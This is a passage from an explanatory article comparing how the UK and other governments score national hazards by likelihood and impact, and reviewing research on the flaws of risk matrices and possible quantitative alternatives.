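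Past attacks also informed the new scenarios. According to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, the government cited WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted the National Health Service in 2017, in its analysis of an attack on health care. But WannaCry happened three years before the 2020 edition, so it wasn't a new development between the two editions. The new scenarios probably account for most of the rise, although the published figures can't be used to separate their effect from that of worsening attacks.

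A risk's position relative to others can change even when its own score does not. A 2023 ITPro headline compared the threats from cyber attacks and chemical weapons, and in the 2025 matrix cyber attacks on infrastructure were still in the same cell as medium-sized CBRN attacks. In 2026 the CBRN attacks moved to a lower likelihood and a higher impact while the cyber score stayed the same, so the comparison no longer holds.

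## How do other governments compare hazards?

Most governments that compare hazards use roughly the same method as the UK, estimating how likely each hazard is and how much harm it would do. But they disagree about what to count as one hazard, whether to combine deaths, costs and other harms into a single score, and whether attacks can share a scale with accidents and natural hazards. A hazard's rank can depend on these choices as much as on how dangerous it is.

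| Country | What officials score | Time scale | Measures of harm | Attacks | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A reasonable worst-case scenario | 2 or 5 years | Seven dimensions, reduced to one score | On the same matrix, over the shorter period | A register (2026), but not the classified assessment |
| Netherlands | Scenarios | 5 years | Damage to national security interests | On the same diagram, with a different way of estimating likelihood | A full analysis (2022) |
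| Switzerland | Scenarios | Average years between events | Damage converted to francs | Rated for plausibility, on a separate chart | A full report (2020) |
| Canada | Scenarios, many in particular places | 5 years, plus a 30-year outlook | Five categories | No separate procedure in the current method | The method and a risk profile (2023) |
| United States | Mostly any event above a threshold | Events per year | Six categories, kept apart | Events per year, as for other hazards | A short summary (2011) |

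### What counts as one hazard

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compared 23 types of event in *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011). Most types covered a range of events rather than a single scenario. For example, DHS counted any earthquake that caused more than $100 million in direct losses and any dam failure that killed at least one person. It then made low, best and high estimates of how many such events happen per year and how much harm they cause.

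Suppose a country has a $100 million earthquake about every five years and a $50 billion one about every 250 years. Under the American approach, earthquakes would be a frequent hazard with mostly moderate but enormously variable losses. British officials would probably score only the larger earthquake, treating it as a rare, catastrophic risk with about a 2% chance of occurring within five years.

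The choice of threshold also affects how frequent a hazard appears. The draft *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), used a threshold of $100 million for floods and wildfires but $1 billion for droughts and winter storms. Droughts and winter storms that cost hundreds of millions happen several times a year in the United States, and FEMA wanted to capture only the exceptional ones. The lower threshold would have made both hazards look far more frequent.

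Norway sets some of its emergency scenarios in specific places. Its civil protection directorate has analysed an earthquake in Bergen and a clay landslide in Trondheim. A planner can work out which roads and hospitals such an event would put out of use, which is much harder when the scenario is only "an earthquake over $100 million". But an earthquake in Bergen is less likely than one somewhere in Norway, so officials can't judge the national danger from the local scenario alone.

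Canada also uses local scenarios, such as an earthquake in Yukon and a wildfire in Quebec. According to Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, officials choose scenarios that represent hazards across the country and include disasters of different sizes. They compare the scenarios by average annualized loss, which is the expected loss per year. For example, a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion has an average annualized loss of $100 million, and so does one that has a 20% chance and would cost $500 million.

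### Whether to add up the harms

In 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security looked at six kinds of harm: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, displacement of people, psychological distress and environmental damage. It decided that combining them into one measure was infeasible, so it did not put a dollar value on deaths. It left officials to decide how much weight to give each kind of harm.

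The American assessment avoids the trade-off between deaths and money built into the UK's scores, but it gives no overall ranking. It doesn't show whether an event that would kill more people is worse than one that would cost more money.

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection converts deaths, environmental damage and other harms into francs, so officials can add them up and multiply the total by the hazard's frequency. People can dispute the valuations, but they are explicit, unlike the UK's.

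The Dutch government chose a method between these two in 2007. Wijnmalen and Pruyt (2009) explained in *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands* that it uses multi-criteria analysis, in which assessors score each scenario on several criteria and then combine the scores. The Dutch analysts did not then multiply impact by likelihood, because they thought a single number would look more precise than it was and would hide whether a risk was likely or severe.

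Canada now has five categories of harm: people, the economy, the environment, government and social function. Participants, who include federal departments, provinces, Indigenous organizations, companies and academics, discuss each scenario and then vote on the size of the harm in each category, from "limited" to "catastrophic". This process involves more people than the UK's expert panels, but voting can't correct for something that none of the voters know.

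In *All Hazards Risk Assessment*, Bayne and Duncan (2013) reviewed an earlier, more elaborate version of the Canadian method as consultants to the government's Centre for Security Science. Assessors had to make 17 judgements just to assess harm to people. The economic scale had 17 levels, from $10,000 to $100 billion, while the Dutch one ran from €10 million to €50 billion. For environmental damage, assessors could enter a duration of at most six years, which the consultants thought too short for a catastrophe. They suspected that much of the exercise's value came from clarifying the scenarios rather than from the scores.

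### A long power cut in three systems

Long power cuts are an example of how much these choices matter. The UK lists them as a single entry, the failure of the whole national grid, and ranks it below a pandemic.

The 2011 US assessment had no entry for failure of the electric grid, though the Department of Homeland Security listed it as something to consider in future editions. Power cuts appeared only as a consequence of other events, such as a solar storm or a cyber attack on infrastructure. A reader would have had to add up the chances from several entries to work out how likely a long power cut was, but most of the results were classified.

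FEMA gave power cuts more attention in 2015 but treated them in two separate ways. It put numbers on a physical attack that cuts the power to at least one metropolitan area for three hours or more, a far milder event than the British one. It listed grid failure in general in a separate group of "cross-cutting" hazards, because the main method required events that didn't overlap. If solar storms and grid failures were both on the main list, the harm from a blackout caused by a solar storm would count twice.

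The UK accepts this overlap. It has separate entries for space weather, cyber attacks and a national power outage, even though space weather or a cyber attack could in principle cause such an outage. This suits planning for common consequences, but it means that adding up the risks on the UK matrix doesn't give a valid total. The American categories are easier to add, but they make it harder to see the overall risk of a danger that has many causes, much as the UK's separate animal disease entries don't show the combined chance of an outbreak.

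Switzerland's 2020 report ranked a long winter electricity shortage as the greatest risk, ahead of a pandemic. The scenario is not a sudden blackout but months of power rationing, which would do huge economic damage. The report measures that damage in francs, so the full amount counts, whereas a scale that stops at "tens of billions" gives anything larger the same score.

Switzerland ranked a severe electricity failure as its top risk, the UK rated it catastrophic but unlikely, and the United States didn't rank it. Real differences between the countries' grids explain some of this variation, but differences in how they defined the event probably explain more.

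The pandemic scenarios aren't equivalent either. DHS assumed that influenza would make a quarter of the population ill and could kill hundreds of thousands of Americans. In the British scenario, half the population falls ill and the death toll per head is at least about four times as high. Even if both governments gave their own scenario a 10% chance, they would disagree about how likely a pandemic of a given severity is.

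### How Canada tried to put attacks and accidents on one scale

In 2010, Public Safety Canada, the department responsible for emergency management, asked for a single graph of all the country's risks to show senior managers, but its two sets of likelihood estimates were incompatible.

For accidents and natural hazards, officials estimated how often an event would happen. They used an 11-level logarithmic scale in which each half-point multiplied the frequency by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. The lowest level was once in 100,000 years.

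Assessors rated attacks in words, using a five-step scale each for technical feasibility, the attackers' capability and their intent. A rating of "extremely capable" needed ample documented evidence that someone could carry out that type of attack, and "moderately capable" needed at least one documented case. An attack that nobody had yet tried would therefore tend to score low, even if it was easy.

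Assessors used the lowest rating as a group's overall feasibility score, so a group that had the money and expertise but couldn't get near the target scored low. This method ranked the attacks by likelihood but didn't estimate their frequency, so it is unclear where to plot an attack rated "moderate" on the same graph as a flood that happens once in 50 years.

A first attempt to match the two scales failed in 2011 because experts from the intelligence service, the transport department and the health department didn't accept the results. Public Safety Canada then went back to the original scores and plotted attacks and other hazards on the same graph in different colours.

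The Centre for Security Science then developed a more careful procedure, which Bayne and Duncan describe:

1. Specialists wrote nine fictitious attacks, ranging from one that might happen every year to one that might happen once in 100,000 years. They sorted these reference scenarios into three groups of three, for high, medium and low likelihood.
2. Within each group, experts compared the attacks two at a time. They said which was more likely, and how much more likely.
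3. Intelligence experts agreed on a frequency for at least one attack in each group.
4. The comparisons then fixed the frequencies of the other two.
5. Assessors estimated the likelihood of a real threat by comparing it with one or more of the nine.

In an invented example, the experts agree that attack A would happen once in 10 years, that B is a third as likely as A, and that C is a tenth as likely as B. B would then happen once in 30 years and C once in 300, so A should be 30 times as likely as C. The experts also compare A with C directly, and if they say A is 10 times as likely, at least one of their judgements is wrong.

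This check can't detect a mistake in the starting point. If A would really happen only once in 100 years, all three frequencies are ten times too high, but the comparisons still agree. The other frequencies depend on the few that the experts choose directly, and intelligence specialists didn't want to give such numbers and would have preferred to keep using words. They told the project that they opposed using probabilities for adaptive attackers because there was little historical data and intelligence reports go out of date.

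Transport Canada objected more broadly that the scoring was based "more on gut feelings than science" and worried that senior managers would have false confidence in the results.

The Centre for Security Science considered its pilot a success. That probably means the experts placed all nine attacks on the scale, since there was no record of real attacks to test their answers against. Bayne and Duncan thought it was too early to tell whether the technique had tangible value, and suggested trying it for another cycle or two. They also recommended showing decision-makers malicious and non-malicious risks separately, although the project was meant to produce a single graph.

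Under Public Safety Canada's current method, hazard experts assign likelihoods from historical data and refine them in discussion, with no calibration step. The first public National Risk Profile, in 2023, covered earthquakes, wildfires and floods, so there was no need to compare them with attacks.

Canada's current method also assesses how ready the country is, which the UK matrix does not. From a list of 38 emergency management capabilities, officials and other participants pick between 15 and 25 that matter for each scenario. They rate each one from 0 to 5 as it is now and as it should be, and the difference is the gap to close. These ratings are opinions and don't include the cost of closing the gap, but they come closer than a position on a matrix to a list of things to do.

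### Vlek's evaluation of the Dutch and British methods

Charles Vlek published the most thorough early academic criticism of these methods. In *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, Vlek (2013) examined the Dutch method from scenario writing to capability analysis. Vlek found that the method was thoroughly worked out, but that its results were not scientifically solid enough to be a reliable basis for policy. Most of the examples were Dutch, though Vlek said the weaknesses were not unique to the Netherlands.

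Several of the criticisms concern how the Dutch analysts compared different kinds of risk. The analysts used a different method to estimate the likelihood of each kind, then put all the results on one diagram. Vlek thought the position of attacks on the diagram was far more uncertain than that of natural or technological hazards, which made the whole ordering less reliable. Vlek also cited the US National Research Council, which had concluded that no single indicator of risk is meaningful for both terrorism and natural disasters.

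Vlek called the Dutch use of "probability × effect" half-hearted. The analysts refused to multiply the two but still used both to give an overall picture of which risks were serious. Without the product or some other rule, it isn't clear whether a likely, moderate risk should come before an unlikely catastrophe. Vlek also found the rules unclear on when the government should accept a risk and when it should spend money to reduce it.

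The remaining criticisms are mostly about who makes the judgements. Stakeholders had little part in the process, and outsiders had few ways to check the experts' work. Vlek warned that an assessment run by experts could pre-empt decisions that belong to politicians. One such decision is how to weigh deaths against environmental damage, which a fixed set of criteria settles before a minister sees the diagram. Vlek also warned of possible false positives, scenarios that make a danger look more real than it is.

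As the main remedy, Vlek proposed external review and validation of the major parts of each assessment. The article started a debate in the same journal. Pruyt, Wijnmalen and Bökkerink were among those who responded, in *What Can We Learn from the Evaluation of the Dutch National Risk Assessment?* (2013). Two of the three had written the 2009 account of the method.

Both countries later changed their systems, though the timing doesn't show that Vlek was the reason. The Dutch editions up to 2014 named ministries and the national security coordinator as responsible, while those from 2016 named a network of analysts from research institutes. This moved the work further from ministers, but the network still does the scoring, so the change didn't add an outside check on the results. The method has also remained mainly qualitative.

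The UK came closer to what Vlek had asked for when it invited the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its methods. But it moved further from Vlek's position on comparing unlike risks in 2019, when it put attacks and other hazards on a single likelihood scale.

### Who gets to see the results

Outsiders can review a risk assessment only if they can see it. The US Department of Homeland Security published seven pages about its 2011 assessment but kept most of the results classified.

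The assessment compared all the events with one another, so classified data on a few of them made the entire comparison classified. Andrew Janca, a physicist who worked on the 2011 assessment and was technical lead for the 2015 update, explains this in *SNRA* (2019), a set of questions and answers for congressional staff. DHS also closed the office that had produced the assessment while it was still writing up the results, which interrupted the peer review.

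For the 2015 update, FEMA replaced some of the classified sources with public ones and moved the rest into a separate document, so that state and local planners would have a version they could use. According to Janca, the White House then wanted to edit the findings. Janca objected in a way that alienated people whose support the project needed, and FEMA never released the update. This is one participant's account, but Janca accepts much of the blame, which makes it somewhat more believable.

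The campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) asked for the documents in 2017. Its *Our Strategic National Risk Assessment Is Missing* (2018) reported that FEMA and another part of DHS had each said the other was responsible for the request. PEER sued and lost. In *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Department of Homeland Security* (2021), a federal judge ruled that the government could withhold the update as an unfinished draft, because neither other agencies nor the White House had approved it. The judge also accepted that releasing it might confuse the public, since FEMA had by then adopted a different assessment, the National THIRA, as its main tool.

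By the time of that ruling, in December 2021, the documents had been on a public website for four months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already cited the draft in a report on electromagnetic threats. The research organisation RAND used the draft's data as a starting point for a new DHS risk assessment method. RAND's description of that method is public, but the companion volume with the hazard summaries is not.

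In March 2025, the White House renewed the US effort by ordering a National Risk Register within 240 days. The register is meant to quantify natural and "malign" risks to infrastructure and the people who use it. Its scope is narrower than that of the 2011 assessment, and it is separate from the US assessment of global catastrophic risks.

A national resilience strategy had followed by June 2026. According to Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026), the government wants to direct resources to the most significant risks instead of preparing for every possible threat. DHS recommended nearly the opposite in 2011, when it found so many serious risks that it advised building capabilities for all hazards. Concentrating on the biggest risks depends much more on ranking them correctly than preparing for all hazards does.

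### What EU members must report, and how countries learn from each other

EU civil protection law requires member states to assess their disaster risks and send the European Commission a summary every three years. The law doesn't impose a common scoring scale, so a flood risk rated "high" in one country's summary isn't necessarily greater than one rated "medium" in another's.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, compared national methods in 2009 and again in 2018. Vlek described the 2009 study as giving national risk assessment "somewhat reserved encouragement". The 2018 review covered 20 countries. Such reviews help governments borrow ideas, but they can't establish which country ranks its risks best, because there is no agreed correct ranking.

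Ireland, for example, has borrowed methods from other countries. *Scanning for Impact*, by McMullan, Reilly and colleagues, reviews the methods of 13 countries and the ways companies look for new dangers. The project, funded by the Irish government and the EU, added a survey to Ireland's 2023 assessment that let officials compare the public's ratings of each risk with the experts'. It also added horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new problems.

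Ireland's horizon scanning is meant for what McMullan and colleagues call emerging risks, which are likely to appear in the medium to long term but aren't ready for a full assessment. An OECD forum described such risks as unquantifiable and without historical precedent. Horizon scanning lets Ireland track a danger without assigning it a probability, much as the UK did in 2019 with its list of risks under review.

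Australia's 2010 strategy for critical infrastructure went further in doubting lists. It preferred organisations to build a general ability to cope with sudden shocks rather than write plans for a fixed set of scenarios. The strategy warned that people tend to dismiss events outside their recent experience without seriously testing whether they are plausible. That is a fair criticism of any register, but a general ability to cope still consists of particular abilities, and someone has to decide how many hospital beds or generators they require.

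## Can a matrix of likelihood and impact rank risks correctly?

A risk matrix can usually separate a very large risk from a very small one, but it can put two risks of similar size in the wrong order. Critics mostly judge the order by expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Some of the errors they describe come from careless scoring and are easy to avoid, but others occur in every matrix because it divides two continuous scales into boxes.

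### A wrong order on the UK bands

Suppose that over the next five years risk A has a 5.1% chance of killing 201 people and risk B has a 24% chance of killing 199. If deaths were the only kind of harm, the UK bands would give these scores:

| Risk | Chance | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Product of scores | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1% | 201 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 10.3 |
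| B | 24% | 199 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 47.8 |

Multiplying the scores ranks A above B, although B's expected deaths are more than four times as high. This order is wrong even for someone who doesn't think risks should be ranked by expected deaths, because the two disasters are practically the same size and B is almost five times as likely.

The NRR plots each risk in a cell and doesn't publish a product of the two scores, though many other organisations multiply them. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) found that the product was the most common formula for a risk score. A reader of the UK grid could still make the same mistake without multiplying, because A's cell is directly above B's.

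The bands also limit how wrong the order can be. Most of them cover roughly a fivefold range, so a single cell covers about a 25-fold range of expected deaths. A risk that scores 4 for both likelihood and impact could have 10 to 250 expected deaths, and one that scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact could have 2 to 50. The ranges overlap between 10 and 50, where both A and B fall.

Two risks can be compared by adding each one's likelihood and impact scores. If the totals differ by at least two points, the risk with the higher total has more expected deaths. If they differ by one point, the risk with the lower total can have up to five times as many expected deaths as the other. If they are equal, the matrix does not rank the risks. This test can fail at the edges of the grid, where some bands are wider or open-ended.

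Adding the scores works because each point stands for a fivefold rise in probability or deaths, so adding points corresponds to multiplying probability by deaths. The product of the scores has no such meaning, so a risk with scores of 4 and 1 ties with one with scores of 2 and 2, even though the first typically has about five times the expected deaths.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to any arithmetic on scores because they are ordinal. Like places in a race, they show order but not the distance between items. The words "high" and "moderate" can't be multiplied, and Krisper argues that replacing them with 3 and 2 doesn't give the product, 6, any meaning. This objection is too strict for the UK's scale for deaths, which has numerical boundaries at regular multiples. But it is fair for the UK's overall impact score, which combines seven kinds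 of harm, because a score of 4 that results from public outrage doesn't correspond to any published quantity.

### What Cox's conditions require of a grid

The best-known argument against matrices is a theorem by the risk analyst Tony Cox. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, considered grids with green cells for low priority, red for high and yellow for anything between. In the simplest version, both axes run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and the true size of a risk is its likelihood multiplied by its impact. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post about the theorem, explains Cox's three conditions:

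- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness.** A small rise in likelihood and impact can't take a risk straight from green to red.
- **Consistent colouring.** Risks of the same size have the same colour. No grid of boxes can fully achieve this, so Cox required it only for the red and green cells.

These conditions leave the designer of a small grid no choice about how to colour it. They prevent a red cell from sharing an edge with a green one. Risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a lower impact has to offset a higher likelihood, while the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, a curve through the middle of that edge would cut across both. Part of the green cell would be above the curve and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks would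 be larger than some red ones.

For a similar reason, no cell in the bottom row or left-hand column should be red. The curve for a small enough risk passes through every cell in that row and column, including the green cell in the corner. A red cell in either would therefore contain some risks smaller than some of those in the green cell.

Cox proved that the whole bottom row and left-hand column must be green, and that no cell in the second row or second column can be red. For a three-coloured grid of four rows and four columns, only one pattern remains:

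| Likelihood | Lowest impact | Second | Third | Highest impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Third | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Second | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Lowest | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Even this grid can put risks in the wrong order. It rates a 24% chance of the worst possible harm green, and a 26% chance of harm at 26% of the maximum yellow. Yet the green risk has the higher expected loss, at 0.24 compared with about 0.07. The conditions guarantee that every red risk has a higher expected loss than every green one, but they don't guarantee that yellow risks are ranked correctly.

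The UK grid has logarithmic bands, so the exact pattern doesn't apply to it. On logarithmic axes, risks of equal size lie on a straight diagonal instead of a curve. But the diagonal slopes down across rectangular cells, so neighbouring cells still cover overlapping ranges of risk.

Cox estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The UK's bands should do much better, because about 60% of pairs would have totals at least two points apart if risks fell evenly across the 25 cells. But the most serious risks have similar totals. In the 2026 edition, a pandemic, the loss of drinking water and terrorism in public places all total 9, so readers can't tell from the scores which is the largest.

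### When a matrix does worse than a coin toss

Cox also showed that a matrix can be worse than useless when likelihood falls as severity rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the example. The grid has only four cells. Risks that are low on both axes get low priority, those that are high on both get high priority, and the rest get medium. Every hazard in the example has a likelihood equal to some constant minus its severity. If the constant is 0.75 and the boundary between low and high is 0.5, three such hazards would be:

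| Likelihood | Severity | Priority on the grid | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The grid gives the largest risk the lowest priority. Among hazards that fit the formula, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low, so the grid gets every comparison between the two ratings wrong, while tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

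Vatanpour and colleagues expect likelihood and impact to be negatively correlated in many real cases, because risk management has made the most serious hazards rarer. A national register probably strengthens this correlation, since departments put forward only their most serious risks. A rare hazard is therefore listed only if it would do great harm, and a milder one only if it is fairly likely.

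The researchers tested the problem on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. HIV was very severe but affected about one donor in a million, while the much milder Epstein-Barr virus affected 90% of donors. Across all 12, the correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81.

The matrix still put the infections in the right categories. Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after adding four invented data points that fitted the same trend. The matrix gave two of these medium priority, although their calculated risk was lower than that of a real virus it had given low priority. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in these data. The test was small and relied on judgements of severity rather than measurements.

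The UK grid has some protection against Cox's extreme case. Apart from the cells at the edges, it correctly orders any two risks whose totals differ by at least two points, whatever the correlation between likelihood and impact. But fewer pairs are that far apart when the correlation is negative, because high scores on one axis tend to go with low scores on the other.

### Range compression and where the bands are cut

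Putting hazards in bands hides the differences in size between those in the same band, which critics call range compression. In the blood data, the calculated risks of infections rated low priority differed by a factor of 1,000.

Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably fall in the top frequency category, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

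In 2013 Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel reviewed how the oil and gas industry uses risk matrices. They narrowed 527 papers to 30 that recommended matrices and demonstrated one, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, JPT's summary of their paper. Most of the 30 papers contained matrices with inconsistent colouring, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. The reviewers also gave the example of a scale that puts all losses above $20 million in the top category. It would treat a loss of just over $20 million the same as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil well blowout cost BP. The UK's top impact band also has no upper limit.

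The three reviewers found that five of the 30 papers gave the lowest numbers to the worst risks, while the rest gave them the highest. This choice shouldn't affect the ranking, but they found that it could if someone multiplies the scores. Suppose scores run from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. A frequent nuisance scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, and a rarer accident scores 3 and 2. The products are 5 and 6, so the accident ranks first. If 1 is the worst score, the nuisance scores 1 and 5 and the accident scores 3 and 4. The products are now 5 and 12, and because lower numbers are worse, the nuisance ranks first.

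Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reported a drilling example from a talk by Bratvold. Ascending scores ranked "severe losses" ahead of preventing a blowout, and reversing the scale alone changed the order. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them avoids this problem.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel then varied the width of the bands and found that a small change could greatly alter the priorities. The ranking of risks A and B is just as sensitive. If the UK had set its boundaries at 6% instead of 5% and at 250 deaths instead of 200, A would score 3 for both likelihood and impact, while B would score 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. B would then rank first, although neither risk had changed. There is no scientific reason to prefer one set of boundaries to the other.

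### How people read a matrix

Even a well-designed matrix is useful only if people read it correctly. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested whether the British public does so in two randomised online experiments, using the UK register's likelihood bands and two hypothetical flood risks.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, one with cells that grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short text. They answered eight basic questions, such as which of two risks was more likely, and 18 harder ones, such as which risk a local government had reduced the most.

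Every group averaged between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8 on the basic questions but did badly on the harder ones. On those, people given the standard matrix averaged 7.6 out of 18 and people given the text averaged 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. People given the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than those given the text, but still averaged under 8.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, compared axes labelled 1 to 5 with axes labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each step meant a fivefold increase. The average score on the harder questions was 7.6 with the ordinary labels and 10.4 with the multiplying ones. Most of that gain remained after the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the new labels off the axis. Changing the shape of the cells or moving the explanatory key made much less difference.

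People probably treat a 4 as slightly more than a 3, when it means about five times as much. The UK still scores its risks from 1 to 5. Its 2020 register did use the growing cells, according to *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research centre that ran the experiments. But in those experiments, the labels helped far more than the cells.

These results may overstate the difficulty for emergency planners. The participants were members of the public, and the minority who had used matrices before did comparatively well with the standard one. But the participants looked at only one or two risks, while a planner has to compare dozens.

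The same centre later studied coloured cells. According to its leaflet, people were biased towards moving a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show the bias. The leaflet doesn't give the size of the effect.

Such a bias could waste a lot of money. Suppose the colour changes between impact scores of 3 and 4. Reducing A's death toll from 201 to 199 would change its colour but prevent only 0.1 expected deaths. Reducing B's likelihood from 24% to 6% would prevent about 36 expected deaths but leave it in the same cell. The researchers recommend leaving out colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

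### Linked and cascading risks

A matrix also leaves out how one risk affects another. Suppose a severe solar storm and a national blackout each have a 10% chance over five years. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If half of all such storms cause a blackout, the chance of both is 5%. The two risks occupy the same cells of the matrix in either case.

Two emergencies can also do more harm if they happen together than if they happen years apart. A flooded region can normally borrow pumps and crews from its neighbours, but not if they are flooded too. Planners cannot account for this by adding up the ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment, under which no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one.

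Network methods replace the separate points with a diagram of causes. Arrows connect each hazard to the failures it could trigger, and each arrow has a probability. In an invented example:

1. A solar storm has a 10% chance of happening over five years, and a 20% chance of causing a national blackout if it does. That gives a 2% chance of a blackout.
2. Other causes add a 1% chance, for a total of about 3%.
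3. A blackout has a 90% chance of cutting off a city's water, so the city has about a 2.7% chance of losing its water this way.
4. Backup generators at the waterworks reduce the 90% to 30%, which lowers the city's chance to about 0.9%.

An analyst can see from the network that the generators protect the city during a blackout, whatever its cause. Separate points on a matrix for solar storms, blackouts and water failures wouldn't show this.

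The drawback is the number of judgements required. The 2026 register has 95 risks, so there are 8,930 possible links from one risk to another. Most are probably negligible, but someone has to decide which ones, and there are few records of one national disaster causing another. Mapping only the main causes of failure for a few essential services would be more practical. The UK register already describes some of these links in words, such as the loss of water and fuel deliveries in a power outage.

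### The case for keeping the matrix

Most defenders of the matrix don't claim that it ranks risks precisely. *Safety Risk Matrices*, the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on military equipment, recommends the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first and which can wait. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) argues that the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. The Canadian consultants Bayne and Duncan came to a similar view of their government's scoring exercise.

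Precise figures can mislead too. A 3% chance of 5,000 deaths gives 150 expected deaths. But if the probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 15%, the expected deaths could range from 25 to 750. Someone who saw only the 150 would probably trust it too much.

The danger of false precision is a good reason to avoid single figures, but a range would solve the problem better than a band, which has the same width however good the evidence is. Krisper points out that banding makes a precise estimate look vaguer than it is, and a very uncertain one look more precise. Sutherland and colleagues also considered false precision and concluded that vague language was worse. They noted that intelligence analysts had used phrases like "serious possibility" for odds ranging from 20% to 80%.

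Another common defence of the matrix is that there are too few data for anything better. Wall replies that the experts who place a risk on a matrix could instead help to model that risk. They would still have to make judgements, but on narrower questions, such as how many pumping stations a flood would disable, and other people could check their answers.

There is little evidence that matrices improve decisions. Cox found little research that rigorously tested this, and Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that they do. This lack of evidence doesn't prove that matrices make decisions worse. Vatanpour and colleagues oppose abandoning matrices but recommend using them only to inform decisions.

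UK officials can therefore probably trust the matrix when it places a pandemic far above a small chemical attack, but they shouldn't use it to rank a pandemic against a water failure.

### What could replace it

Some critics want organisations to stop using matrices altogether. Krisper recommends fully quantitative methods, and *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis in petroleum engineering, recommends formal decision analysis. There are three main alternatives:

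| Method | Result | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | One number for each risk | A probability and an amount of harm for each scenario | Treats a likely small disaster and a rare huge one as equal |
| Curve of frequency against deaths | The chance of at least 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths | Records or models of events of many sizes | Two curves can cross, which leaves no single order |
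| Full distribution | The probability of every level of harm | Models of how often events happen, how strong they are and what they damage | Expensive, and very hard to build for attacks |

Expected loss needs the least data and would correctly put B ahead of A. To include several kinds of harm, officials would need to convert them into one unit, as the Swiss do with francs. A 50% chance of 100 deaths and a 0.5% chance of 10,000 deaths both give 50 expected deaths, but a government might reasonably worry more about the larger disaster, which could overwhelm its hospitals. Expected loss also covers only the scenario that officials choose, so the figure for one severe flood leaves out milder ones.

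A curve of frequency against deaths shows, for every number of deaths, the chance per year of an event that kills at least that many people. Suppose landslides have a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing at least 10 people, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing at least 1,000. For dam failures, the chances are 1 in 200 and 1 in 400. Dam failures are then less likely than landslides to kill at least 10 people, but more likely to kill at least 1,000. A matrix shows only one point from each curve, so the choice of scenario could decide which hazard seems worse.

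Krisper favours a version of this that uses financial losses, called a loss exceedance curve. Decision-makers draw a second curve showing the losses they would tolerate, such as the most they would accept a 10% chance of losing, and compare the two. Both kinds of curve work best for hazards with long records, such as floods, though even those records contain few of the largest events.

Wall explains how to build a full distribution for the cost of earthquakes over 20 years. Geologists provide the average number of earthquakes per year and the spread of their magnitudes. Engineers and insurers provide a model of the damage at each magnitude. A computer then simulates the 20 years many times, drawing the number and magnitudes of the earthquakes at random, and records how often each total cost occurs.

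The distribution alone doesn't show whether the risk is worth reducing. Wall combines it with a formula for how strongly the decision-maker dislikes costs above a reference point. With a reference point of 20 in Wall's units, the earthquake risk is significant, but with one above about 28, it is insignificant. Choosing the reference point is a political judgement. A matrix also requires this judgement, but it is hidden in the boundaries and colours.

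The UK could improve its register without adopting any of these methods in full. Officials could publish the estimates behind the scores, with their ranges, at least for risks that aren't sensitive. Readers could then see that B is worse than A. Publishing estimates wouldn't help with harms such as public outrage, which have no natural unit.

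## What do short time horizons and capped impact scales leave out?

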